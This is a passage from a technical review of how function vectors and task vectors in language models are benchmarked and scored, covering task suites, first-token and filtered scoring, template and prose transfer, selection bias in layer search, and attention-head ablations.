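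The word-pair and translation data needed more cleaning because they often listed several outputs for one input. The antonym data paired "simple" with both "difficult" and "complex", and the Spanish dictionary gave both "respuesta" and "contestar" for "answer". Todd and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten demonstrations, had it answer the ambiguous inputs, and checked its answers by hand before keeping them. This leaves one output for each input. It also selects the answers GPT-4 is most likely to give, which probably makes the tasks a little easier for other language models.

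Todd and colleagues removed cognates from the translation data, presumably because a model could otherwise score by copying the English word. For antonyms and synonyms, they kept only pairs in which both words are a single token. This makes scoring simple, since the model's next token is the whole answer, but it excludes rarer words and depends on the tokenizer, as a word that is one token for GPT-J may be two for Llama 2. When an answer has several tokens, they score only the first. *Steerable but Not Decodable* is stricter. It uses 12 tasks and eight templates, with 60 to 95 items per task, and every answer is a single token under three different tokenizers.

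The finished data sets differ greatly in size:

| Task | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5,200 |
| English to German | 5,154 |
| English to French | 4,705 |
| Synonym | 2,881 |
| Antonym | 2,398 |
| Sentiment | 1,167 |
| Country to capital | 197 |

The capitals set can hardly grow, because there are only about 200 countries. Each prompt with ten demonstrations and a query uses more than 5% of the set, so the same countries often recur across prompts. An antonym prompt of the same length uses less than 0.5% of the antonym set.

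### Which tasks a model has to pass

When a model cannot do a task from demonstrations, a failed function vector shows nothing about the method. This is why Todd and colleagues drop tasks on which the model does not beat the accuracy of a majority-label guess:

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the most common output}}{\text{total number of pairs}}$$

For a balanced sentiment set, the baseline is 50%. For the 197 capitals, it is roughly 0.5% because each capital appears about once, so a model could pass by getting two right. The rule is therefore demanding for tasks with few outputs but very easy to pass when nearly every input has its own output. For tasks that select an item from a list, the baseline is one divided by the length of the list. GPT-J could not beat this baseline when asked for the alphabetically first word, and Llama 2 13B failed at capitalising the second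 letter of a word. Neither is on the published task list.

The number of tasks varies by model because the rule depends on the model. The counts also differ because the list of 37 tasks has one entry for "pick the first item", while the result charts show three-item and five-item lists separately.

| Where the count comes from | Abstractive | Extractive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 24 | 13 | 37 |
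| Few-shot accuracy, GPT-J | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| Few-shot accuracy, Llama 2 13B | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| Function vectors, GPT-J | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Function vectors, Llama 2 13B | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| Function vectors, Llama 2 70B | 20 | 22 | 42 |

The paper gives its number of tasks as "over 40." Four of these totals are above 40, but the published list has 37 tasks and the total for function vectors on GPT-J is exactly 40.

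Todd and colleagues put their code and data online, and later researchers choose tasks from the release to suit their experiments. Yin and Steinhardt took 37 tasks and split them at random, using 26 to find function-vector heads and 11 to test what happens without those heads. The split ensures that the heads are not tested on the same tasks used to find them. They then added eight tasks to the test group, four that vary existing tasks and four that require the model to track which attribute belongs to which entity. The study therefore covers 45 tasks but reports average accuracy over the 19 in the test group.

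The selection affects the results. Todd and colleagues report most of their findings on six tasks that they call representative: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. They give averages for 34 more tasks separately. (Those are not the 34 tasks that Şahin and colleagues use to compare models.)

| Model and prompt | Six main tasks | 34 additional tasks |
|---|---|---|
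| GPT-J, zero-shot | 57.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 83.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Function vectors do better on the six main tasks in every row, by 3.5 to 11.4 percentage points. The method clearly works on other tasks too, but a paper that tests only these six will probably overstate how well it works in general. On GPT-J, function vectors failed almost completely on some of the 34 tasks, including giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, lowercasing the first letter, and naming an athlete's sport.

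### A smaller and more uniform suite

Hendel and colleagues sort their 18 tasks into four categories:

| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | First letter of a list, last letter of a list, next letter, previous letter, to lowercase, to uppercase |
| Translation | French to English, Spanish to English, English to French, English to Spanish |
| Linguistic | "-ing" form, past tense, plural, antonym |
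| Factual knowledge | Country to capital, person to native language, location to continent, person or location to religion |

Every output is a single token, so scoring is simpler than in the larger suite. A program generated the algorithmic tasks, so they contain no factual mistakes and each input has only one correct answer. Several tasks also share inputs. For example, the letter "a" becomes "b" in one task and "A" in another, so the model cannot tell from the query alone which task to do. This overlap made it possible to give a model demonstrations of one task and inject the vector of another.

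The drawback is that the suite covers less. It has no tasks that involve classifying sentences or finding names, and its four single-letter tasks have at most 26 inputs each. Tasks that share a name with one of Todd and colleagues' tasks also use different data. For example, Hendel and colleagues took their plurals from a list of irregular nouns and restricted antonyms to adjectives. Antonym scores from the two suites therefore measure performance on different words, even when the prompts and models are the same.

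### Thousands of tasks from instructions

Forty tasks is still a small sample of what people ask language models to do. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, introduced a much larger set called QuiteAFew, with 3,096 tasks and 30 input-output pairs for each. (Their comparison with earlier work credits Hendel and colleagues with 11 tasks, which is the number of examples in that paper's main text rather than the full 18.)

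They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs, written by an OpenAI model. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rejected instructions that allowed fewer than 30 different inputs, such as naming the largest city on a continent, and those without a checkable answer, such as finding a good restaurant near an address. Qwen-2.5-72B and the larger Qwen3-235B then used each remaining instruction and its original example to write new input-output pairs. The prompts for the tested model show only the pairs, so it has to infer the task.

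The resulting tasks range from classification and translation to rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole. The hyperbole task is not a mapping in the sense above, because each input has many good outputs. "The house was older than the hills" is a good hyperbole for an old house, but so are many other sentences. Exact matching doesn't work here, so a language model is given the instruction, the input and one expected output, and grades each answer from 0 to 10 for format and again for correctness.

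Tikhonov and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues, substituting a saved state at the final arrow. For each task they drew eight pairs at random, used seven as demonstrations and the eighth as the query, and averaged the results over ten draws. On 1,000 of the tasks, vectors worked best at layer 15 of the model's 32, which agrees with earlier work where middle layers also did best. Tasks whose instruction begins with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" improved markedly at that layer, while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored about the same at every layer.

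Average correctness with the vectors stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer, and the researchers conclude that task vectors work on only a small subset of the tasks. Because some tasks are easy without any vector, they compared each task's gain over the bare query with its shortfall from the few-shot score. The tasks with large gains and small shortfalls included translating into French, sorting topics into four categories and turning a statement into a command. The vectors failed at sorting a list of objects by type. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector repeated the three words in different orders, whereas with demonstrations it labelled the banana a fruit and the shark an animal. The vectors failed in a similar way at labelling the parts of speech in a sentence.

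Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that a vector may convey that the answer should be one of several classes without conveying what the classes mean. That may be right, but the grading instructions would produce a gap anyway. Under those instructions, any class label gets a high format score even if it is the wrong label, so an answer can easily have the right format and the wrong content, but rarely the reverse.

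The published examples also show that the scoring can be loose. In one of the successes, the vector's French translation begins "Ce livre" ("This book") where the English has "The novel". In the parts-of-speech example, the few-shot answer that counts as solving the task labels the "to" in "to travel" an adverb. An exact-match test would mark both wrong. QuiteAFew is very broad, but its scores depend on one language model's judgement about pairs that other language models wrote. It has also been tested on only one model so far, Llama-3-8B, so the best layer and the pattern of successes may be specific to that model.

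### Whether complex tasks need several vectors

Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures. The vector might contain everything the task needs, but mixed with noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere in the language model. To investigate, they made a compound task that turns a car advertisement into a short record in JSON, a common data format. The record always gives the colour, the city and the car model, in that order. The prompt had seven demonstrations.

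The researchers measured the probability of the correct token at six points in the record, for 100 pairs of prompts and test advertisements, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no demonstrations and no vector. In the second, it got one ordinary task vector at the arrow before the record. In the third, it got a new vector at each point, taken from the matching position in the last demonstration's record.

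| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made practically no difference, while the separate vectors helped in every case. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that a complex task involves several vectors, one for each subtask, and that a single vector can miss critical information.

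The three field names are weak evidence for this. They are the same in every record, so a state saved just before "color" may contain only a prediction that "color" comes next. The colours, cities and models are better evidence because they differ between advertisements. A vector from a demonstration about a grey car can help the model write "red" for a red car, so it must convey something like "the colour goes here".

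However, the experiment compares six injections with just one, which is made at a token before any of the measured predictions. A fairer comparison would inject the same vector at every step, as Todd and colleagues do with a function vector when a model writes several words. The experiment shows that one injection at the arrow is not enough for this task, but it doesn't test whether one vector would be enough if it were injected at every step. The result fits that of Li and colleagues, who saw usable task vectors appear mainly at the token just before the answer.

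Compound tasks with short answers give mixed results. Todd and colleagues built several by combining a choice from a list with a second step, such as giving the capital of the last country in the list. Besides extracting a vector for the compound task directly, they calculated one from the vectors of three simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last item}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

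On GPT-J, the calculated vector scored 0.60 on zero-shot prompts, the extracted vector 0.15, and ten demonstrations 0.32. So a single vector can make a model carry out two steps, even when the vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task mostly fails. But the calculated vector scored only 0.07 on giving the antonym of the last word in a list, where demonstrations scored 0.25. On giving the past tense of the last verb, it scored 0.29 and demonstrations 0.89. Whether one vector is enough seems to depend on which steps the task combines, not just how many.

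### Numbers and pictures instead of words

A word task can never fully separate inferring the rule from knowing the words. Saglam and colleagues avoid the problem with a benchmark of numerical functions. The model is a small transformer with 9.5 million parameters, which learned from prompts of numbers and not from text. Each prompt lists inputs $x_i$ with their values $f(x_i)$ and ends with a new input. In the simplest class of functions,

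$$f(x) = w^\top x$$

where the weights $w$ are random and different for each task. If $x$ has $m$ components, then $m$ demonstrations with linearly independent inputs determine $w$ completely. Within this class, it is therefore possible to say exactly when the demonstrations identify the task. The other two classes are sparse linear functions, in which most weights are zero, and small two-layer neural networks. The score is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, so a near miss counts as better than a wild guess.

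To test a vector, the researchers need prompts from which the model cannot infer the function on its own. They argue that shuffling the outputs does not suit regression, so they use prompts longer than those in training. The model was trained on prompts with up to 41 demonstrations for linear functions and 101 for neural networks, and it performs badly on longer ones because it never learned to handle the later positions. Adding a vector that encodes the function should restore the model's predictions. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, while in-context vectors made performance worse. The researchers' own learned vectors brought performance on long prompts close to what the model achieved at the training length.

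This test mixes two abilities, since a vector could succeed by encoding the function or by repairing the model's handling of long prompts. Saglam and colleagues say they do not aim to solve the length problem. To check whether a simple repair could explain the vector's success, they fine-tuned the model on long prompts with LoRA, a standard method that adjusts a small share of a model's weights. LoRA changed about 196,000 numbers and brought no notable improvement, while their method learned only 96, which makes that explanation less likely. The benchmark has excellent control and an unlimited supply of new tasks, but it covers three kinds of function in a tiny specialised model, and results may not carry over to models that learned from text.

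*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that take images as well as text. In each demonstration, the input is an image and the name of one object, and the output is the name of a related object. If the relation is "above", for example, the model has to name whatever is above the object named in the query.

The synthetic images place one object in the centre, four others above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth far away as a distractor. The same image and query word therefore have four different correct answers, and only the demonstrations show which one applies. Few word tasks are controlled this tightly. The uninformative prompts are also more carefully balanced than ordinary shuffled prompts, because their four demonstrations show each of the four relations once and so favour none of them.

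The models can barely do the task. After four demonstrations, the newer of the two models, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 26.8% of the synthetic queries correctly, and the older OpenFlamingo 9.7%. Naming one of the other five objects at random would score 20%. When Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on images of objects that had not appeared before, it scored 21.3% with demonstrations and 23.3% with the extracted function vectors. Training the vectors further, with the model unchanged, raised the score to 72.2%. The model can evidently locate and name the objects, so it seems to have trouble inferring the relation from demonstrations, which would leave little information about the relation in the extracted vectors.

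Fu and colleagues also used real photographs, with seven spatial relations and five actions such as riding and carrying. Qwen3-VL reached 31.6% on the spatial relations and 57.7% on the actions after four demonstrations. Photographs make the test more realistic but bring back the ambiguity that synthetic images had removed. For example, an object to the left of another is often also next to it, and the set includes both relations.

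### One skill in four output formats

Defining a task as a mapping also means that one skill can count as several tasks if a model can show it in more than one way. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests whether models can find the negation word in a sentence and its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and the scope runs to the end of the sentence. The study uses four formats for the scope, in which the model copies out the phrase, repeats the sentence with brackets around the scope, gives only the last word of the scope, or writes a 0 or 1 for every token.

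A linguist would call this one skill, but it is four different mappings, and the models' accuracy after ten demonstrations varies enormously between them:

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied phrase | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope, brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope, last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
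| Scope, 0 or 1 per token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3-4B copies the right phrase 76% of the time but gives the phrase's last word only 32.6% of the time, although anyone who can find the phrase can also find its last word. The model probably has trouble inferring the task from the demonstrations. In the example, "often" is the last word of the scope, but it is also the last word of the sentence and its only adverb of frequency, so the answer fits several tasks. The whole phrase is a much more informative output because it shows where the scope begins and ends.

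The negation study then injected function vectors and task vectors, counting only queries that the model had answered correctly after demonstrations. At the best layers, accuracy on finding the negation word was about 90% for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on finding the scope ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the format and the kind of vector. Longer answers may explain part of the difference, but the last-word format, which requires only one word, was also difficult.

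The sentences come from real reviews in which people marked the negation words and their scope, so the answers do not depend on a language model. The 1,078 test sentences are plenty for two tasks. The study covers only "not", "no" and "n't", and only cases where the scope follows the negation word. Its baselines are harder to beat than guessing the majority label. Neither model beats the baseline at finding the negation word, which is the only task in the set for which the vectors work well.

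## How a function vector is scored

The score of a function vector is the share of test queries that a model answers correctly once researchers have added the vector to its residual stream. Todd and colleagues set out the procedure that most later papers adapt. On GPT-J, a run for one task goes as follows:

1. Choose queries from the task's test set, keeping only those that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations.
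2. Put each query into a prompt. For "full", the zero-shot prompt is "Q: full" on one line and "A:" on the next.
3. Run the model and add the task's vector to the residual stream at the last token, the colon after "A". The addition happens at layer 9 of 28, about a third of the way up.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the most probable next token.
5. Compare this token with the first token of the correct answer. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

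The mean over queries is the accuracy for one task and one random seed. Todd and colleagues repeat the run with five seeds and average over seeds and tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|Q_{t,s}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{t,s}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{w}(q, v_t) = y_q^{(1)}\big]$$

Here $Q_{t,s}$ is the set of queries for task $t$ and seed $s$, $\hat{w}(q, v_t)$ is the model's top token with the vector added, and $y_q^{(1)}$ is the first token of the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The same run without the vector gives the baseline.

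### What first-token scoring miscounts

Comparing only first tokens can give credit for a wrong answer. The capital of El Salvador is San Salvador and the capital of Costa Rica is San José. If "San" is a token, a model about to answer "San José" for El Salvador scores a point. The antonym and synonym sets avoid this problem because all their answers are single tokens.

The opposite mistake, marking a good answer wrong, is probably more common. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from prompts that had an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", instead of demonstrations. They then examined 41 antonym queries that the vectors had failed. In 26 of them, the model's token was either a synonym of the listed answer, such as "bad" for "evil", or a prefix such as "un-" that could begin a valid antonym. Counting these as correct raises the accuracy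 from about 0.89 (inferred from the counts) to 0.96. That is a little generous, since a model that starts with "un-" may still produce the wrong word.

A score based on the top token also does not reflect changes further down the ranking. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J gets "wolf" wrong, but Todd and colleagues found that the vector still raised the log probability of "lou", the start of "loup", by 6.3. This made the token more than 500 times as likely, though it presumably started from a very low probability. For "advertisement", the vector promoted the start of "publicité", the translation listed in the data set, and the start of "annonce", another valid translation that would score zero.

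Some researchers let the model write several tokens and search its output for the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* does this with up to five tokens for most of its tasks. This lets the model finish a long word or put "the" before its answer. However, searching for a string creates new false positives. "Unhappy" contains "happy", and every word contains its own first letter, so a model that repeats the query could pass a first-letter task.

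No version of the score shows which task the model was doing when it answered correctly. The forum post *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check* describes vectors that tripled zero-shot accuracy but encoded a different task from the intended one.

### Zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

On a zero-shot prompt, the vector has to supply both the kind of answer and the rule. On a shuffled-label prompt it mainly has to supply the rule, but against ten pairs that break it. In 2023, Todd and colleagues got these results on their six main tasks:

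| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

GPT-J gains 52 percentage points in both conditions, but from different baselines. The vector closes 85% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score with shuffled labels, but only 55% on zero-shot prompts. So when GPT-J fails on a zero-shot prompt, the vector often seems to convey the rule well enough but to lack something that shuffled demonstrations supply, such as the format or the kind of answer. Llama 2 70B does much better on zero-shot prompts, where its vectors close 82% of the gap.

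Among the 34 further tasks, GPT-J's failures on sentiment and on naming an athlete's sport are odd, because both vectors evidently contain information about the possible answers. Todd and colleagues converted each vector directly into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies after its last layer. The top tokens were "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment vector, and "basketball", "football" and "soccer" for the sport vector. However, adding the vectors to the stream at an early layer did not make the model use this information.

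Papers that reuse these conditions sometimes change the details. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on shuffled-label prompts with three demonstrations instead of ten. Three mismatched pairs give the model less information about the kind of answer expected, but also fewer misleading examples to overcome, so the paper's "shuffled-label accuracy" measures something slightly different.

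### New templates

A vector extracted from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" might work only in that format. To test this, Todd and colleagues added vectors from the original template to prompts in 20 others. Some templates use other labels, such as "input:" and "output:". Others use an arrow or mathematical notation, with "x:" before the input and "f(x):" before the output. One puts "A:" before the input, although that label marks the output in the original.

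| GPT-J on six tasks | No vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original template | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Zero-shot, 20 new templates | 6.2 ± 4.3% | 40.0 ± 16.7% |
| Shuffled labels, original template | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Shuffled labels, 20 new templates | 32.3 ± 12.8% | 76.2 ± 13.8% |

Todd and colleagues describe performance as similar to that in the original template, despite the higher variance. That seems too favourable for the zero-shot case, where accuracy drops by 17.5 points, almost a third of the original score. The vectors clearly work outside their own template, since 40.0% is far above 6.2%. But with a spread of 16.7 points, a test on one new template could easily give anything from about 25% to 55%.

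*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses eight templates per task and tests the vector extracted with each template on the other seven, giving 56 ordered pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors scored 0.74 whether or not the extraction and test templates matched. English to Spanish fell from 0.83 to 0.66 when they differed, the largest drop for this model. These vectors appear to transfer much better than GPT-J's, but the test is easier than Todd and colleagues', whose templates give no hint of the task. Here each template contains a word that gives the task away, as in "The opposite of full is". The test prompt therefore already identifies the task, and the vector only has to make the model perform it.

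### Natural sentences

The last condition removes the question-and-answer format. Todd and colleagues put the query word into an unfinished sentence, such as "The word 'full', means", and have GPT-J generate five more tokens, or ten for capitals. They add the vector at the end of the prompt and again at each new token, then check whether the continuation contains the correct answer. This tests whether the vector can trigger the task in ordinary prose, where many other continuations are possible.

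Each task had five sentences except capitals, which had three. The zero-shot column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, where the six tasks average 52.2%.

| Task | Zero-shot prompt | Lowest-scoring sentence | Highest-scoring sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 46.0% | 67.7% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 76.1% | 97.8% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 19.0% | 51.2% |
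| Past tense | 19.7% | 16.1% | 67.2% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 36.0% | 82.9% |

Without a vector, GPT-J named the capital less than 13% of the time for nearly all of these sentences. The exception was "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", where it named the capital 23.2% of the time because a capital is a natural thing to recommend.

In the sentence test, the answer can appear anywhere in the continuation and the model receives the vector several times. In the zero-shot test, the model receives the vector once and its first token must be correct. This difference in scoring may explain much of the improvement on plurals and the past tense, so the table does not establish that vectors work better in prose. The wording of the sentence also matters. "When I think of x, I usually" had the lowest score on four of the six tasks, perhaps because the model tends to continue with "think of" and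 uses two of its five tokens before it reaches an answer.

When the prompt was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector still made GPT-J produce the listed antonym 52.7% of the time. For "injure", the model completed the sentence with "heal". The vector can therefore override a prompt that plainly states a different task, at least in a model of this size.

The score does not depend on anything else the model writes. With the capitals vector, GPT-J correctly recommended Rome to a traveller in Italy and then called it "the largest city in the world". In an example from Pham and colleagues, a model steered with their English-to-Spanish vector replies to "I love Yellowstone National Park." with "Me too!" and then asks in Spanish whether the reader likes Yellowstone. They present this as successful steering towards translation, but the model switched to Spanish without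 translating the sentence.

### Which queries count

When the vector is scored only on queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, facts that the model never learned don't lower the score. Todd and colleagues describe this filtered score as the proportion of the model's task performance that the vector encodes.

Let $r$ be the model's ten-shot accuracy, $a$ the vector's accuracy on the queries that pass the filter, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. The accuracy over all queries is then

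$$\text{accuracy on all queries} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

and the filtered score is just $a$. If $r = 0.8$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, the filter raises the reported number from 0.48 to 0.60. In practice the effect was small. When Todd and colleagues reran GPT-J without the filter, accuracy hardly changed, with slight drops on a few tasks. The equation allows this in two ways. Either the model knew nearly all the answers from demonstrations, or the vector did almost as well on the queries that the demonstrations had failed.

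The filter could matter much more on harder tasks, and it can hide a vector's successes as well as its failures. Todd and colleagues did not use it for their compound tasks. One of these is to pick the last word of a list and capitalise its first letter. GPT-J scored 0.75 on this task after ten demonstrations, while the extracted vector scored 0.76 and the vector calculated from simpler tasks scored 0.95. The calculated vector must therefore have correctly answered many queries that the model got wrong from demonstrations, and the filter would have discarded all of them.

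Pham and colleagues filter more heavily. They keep an instruction only if the model makes at least 20 successful predictions with it, drop three tasks whose instructions do not fit the task, and average over the five best instructions for each model and task. This is reasonable for their aim of comparing ways to build a vector, but the resulting accuracies are weak evidence of how a typical instruction performs.

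### Raw accuracy and recovered accuracy

Another way to account for a model's ability is to divide the vector's accuracy by the model's few-shot accuracy. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) report this ratio as the share of five-shot accuracy that the vector recovers. Their printed formula divides for each prompt before averaging, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model misses a query with five demonstrations, so they presumably divided one overall accuracy by the other.

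The recovered share can reverse a comparison between tasks, as Hendel and colleagues' results show. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies:

| Task and model | Query alone | With task vector | After demonstrations | Share recovered | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous letter, GPT-J | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 86% | 81% |
| Last item of a list, GPT-J | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 64% | 53% |
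| First item of a list, LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |

GPT-J's list vector has much higher raw accuracy than its previous-letter vector but recovers a smaller share of few-shot accuracy, because demonstrations do not help GPT-J much with the previous letter either. The final column subtracts the bare-query accuracy from both the vector's accuracy and the few-shot accuracy before dividing, which excludes what the model gets right without help. This matters most for LLaMA 30B, where a vector that recovers 98% of few-shot accuracy added only 0.02 to bare-query accuracy. All these ratios are unstable when the divisor is small. With a gain of 0.04, as in the last row, one or two queries could change the result completely.

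Unlike the recovered share, the filtered score depends on whether the vector and the demonstrations succeed on the same queries. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 queries correctly after demonstrations, and with the vector it answers only the other 50 correctly. The recovered share is then 100% and the filtered score is zero, though real vectors will not be this extreme.

### Averaging over tasks

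Todd and colleagues report macro-averages, in which every task counts equally. Pooling all the queries instead would give large data sets more weight. GPT-J's vectors scored 48.2% on antonyms and 83.2% on capitals, which gives a macro-average of 65.7%. The full data sets contain 2,398 antonym pairs but only 197 capitals, and weighting the two scores by these sizes gives 50.9%, only 2.7 points above the antonym score.

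A macro-average seems the better choice here, because the number of pairs mostly reflects how easy they were to collect. But each capital then counts about twelve times as much as each antonym pair, so a few mistakes in a small data set can move the average noticeably. The average also depends on how the suite divides skills into tasks, so translation counts three times if it is split into three tasks.

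### Which layer and strength

Todd and colleagues inject the vector at the same layer for every task. This is a sensible default for the models they tested, because the vectors generally work best in the early and middle layers and their effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way up. However, a task scores too low if its vector works best at a different layer. Hendel and colleagues instead choose the layer using separate development examples.

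*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight injection strengths. For a model with 32 layers, that means at least 256 settings, on tasks with 60 to 95 pairs. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the settings are equally good. For example, if ten settings all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and each is tested on 50 pairs, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The highest of the ten would average about 0.61 if their errors were independent. The errors are not independent when every setting is tested on the same queries, so the real bias is smaller, but it always favours the method with more settings to try.

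Da Silva and colleagues show how much a search can change the picture. They tested function vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, with 50 test pairs per task. The default condition used a strength of 1 and one of two head counts. The search tried eight strengths and eight head counts. In both conditions, they took the best result over all layers. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each level:

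| Method | At least 50% of five-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors do worse than task vectors at every level with default settings but better with the full search, so the result of a comparison depends on how thoroughly the function vectors are tuned. Some of the improvement from the search must be selection bias, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best setting on the same pairs they used to report results. But this bias can hardly explain a rise from 20% to 52%. On country capitals, for example, the vector for Mistral 7B had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, far more than the default, and it kept improving up to 512.

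They report the average score over layers as well as the score at the best layer. Task vectors often had a high peak and a low average, which suggests that they depend heavily on injection at the right layer, and the peak score alone would not show this.

The bias can be avoided with enough data. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used 256 development examples to choose the number of heads and the strength for a task that involves tracking a changing state, then scored the vector on 400 new examples with both settings fixed. It also computed the averages and the head rankings from separate examples. The capitals set is too small to split this way.

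Adding each head's average output at its own layer removes the need to choose a layer. Pham and colleagues found that this beat a single injection at its best layer in all three models they tested, by up to 0.156.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two methods each produce an antonym vector for the same model, and a researcher tests both on the same 100 queries. Given ten demonstrations, the model answers 60 of the queries correctly.

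| Vector and layer | Correct among the 60 | Correct among the other 40 | Filtered accuracy | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 9 | 42 | 3 | 70% | 45% |
| A, layer 12 | 39 | 3 | 65% | 42% |
| B, layer 9 | 36 | 16 | 60% | 52% |
| B, layer 12 | 48 | 15 | 80% | 63% |

With the filter and injection fixed at layer 9, vector A scores 70% and vector B scores 60%. Without the filter, B scores higher at the same layer, 52% to 45%, because it produces the right answer on many queries that the model gets wrong after demonstrations. With the filter and each vector injected at its best layer, B also scores higher, 80% to 70%.

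Using the recovered share instead of raw accuracy would not change the order in any of these comparisons, because each vector's accuracy is divided by the same number, the 60% that the model scores after demonstrations. The recovered share can only change a ranking that covers different tasks or models, or one based on an average over several tasks.

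## Comparing models on the task suites

Researchers also use the tasks to compare models, usually by measuring few-shot accuracy without using a function vector. They may compare different models, one model before and after disabling some of its attention heads, or two models trained in different ways.

The filter that discards queries a model cannot answer from demonstrations is one of the rules for scoring vectors that do not suit comparisons between models. Those failures are part of the result, and filtering each model separately would test them on different questions. But without a filter, a model that knows more capitals will score higher on capitals even if it is no better at learning from demonstrations. A difference in knowledge is a less likely explanation when the comparison is between one model with and without certain heads disabled, or between two models trained on the same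 text.

### Disabling attention heads

Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads to test whether few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads or on induction heads. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the head's average indirect effect, and the induction score comes from a test on repeated random tokens, like the one Todd and colleagues used.

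They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that had the highest scores of one kind, and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on the 19 tasks they had kept for testing. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads.

In the first round, disabling function-vector heads cost the most accuracy, but disabling induction heads also cost more than disabling random ones. The trouble is that the two scores are correlated. Few heads are in the top 2% on both, but in most models the top function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse is also true. A researcher who disables 20% of the heads by induction score therefore disables many function-vector heads too. In a second round, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of the other kind:

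| Heads disabled | Few-shot accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Highest function-vector scores | The most, with a wider gap in larger models |
| Highest induction scores | Less, but more than with random heads |
| Highest function-vector scores, sparing top induction heads | Still a large loss |
| Highest induction scores, sparing top function-vector heads | About the same as with random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters |

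They plot these losses as curves and give no percentages. The ordering is still clear, and it also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with another head's output. Most of the damage from disabling induction heads in the first round seems to have come from heads that do both jobs.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally. That model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and sparing that head controls for very little. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads.

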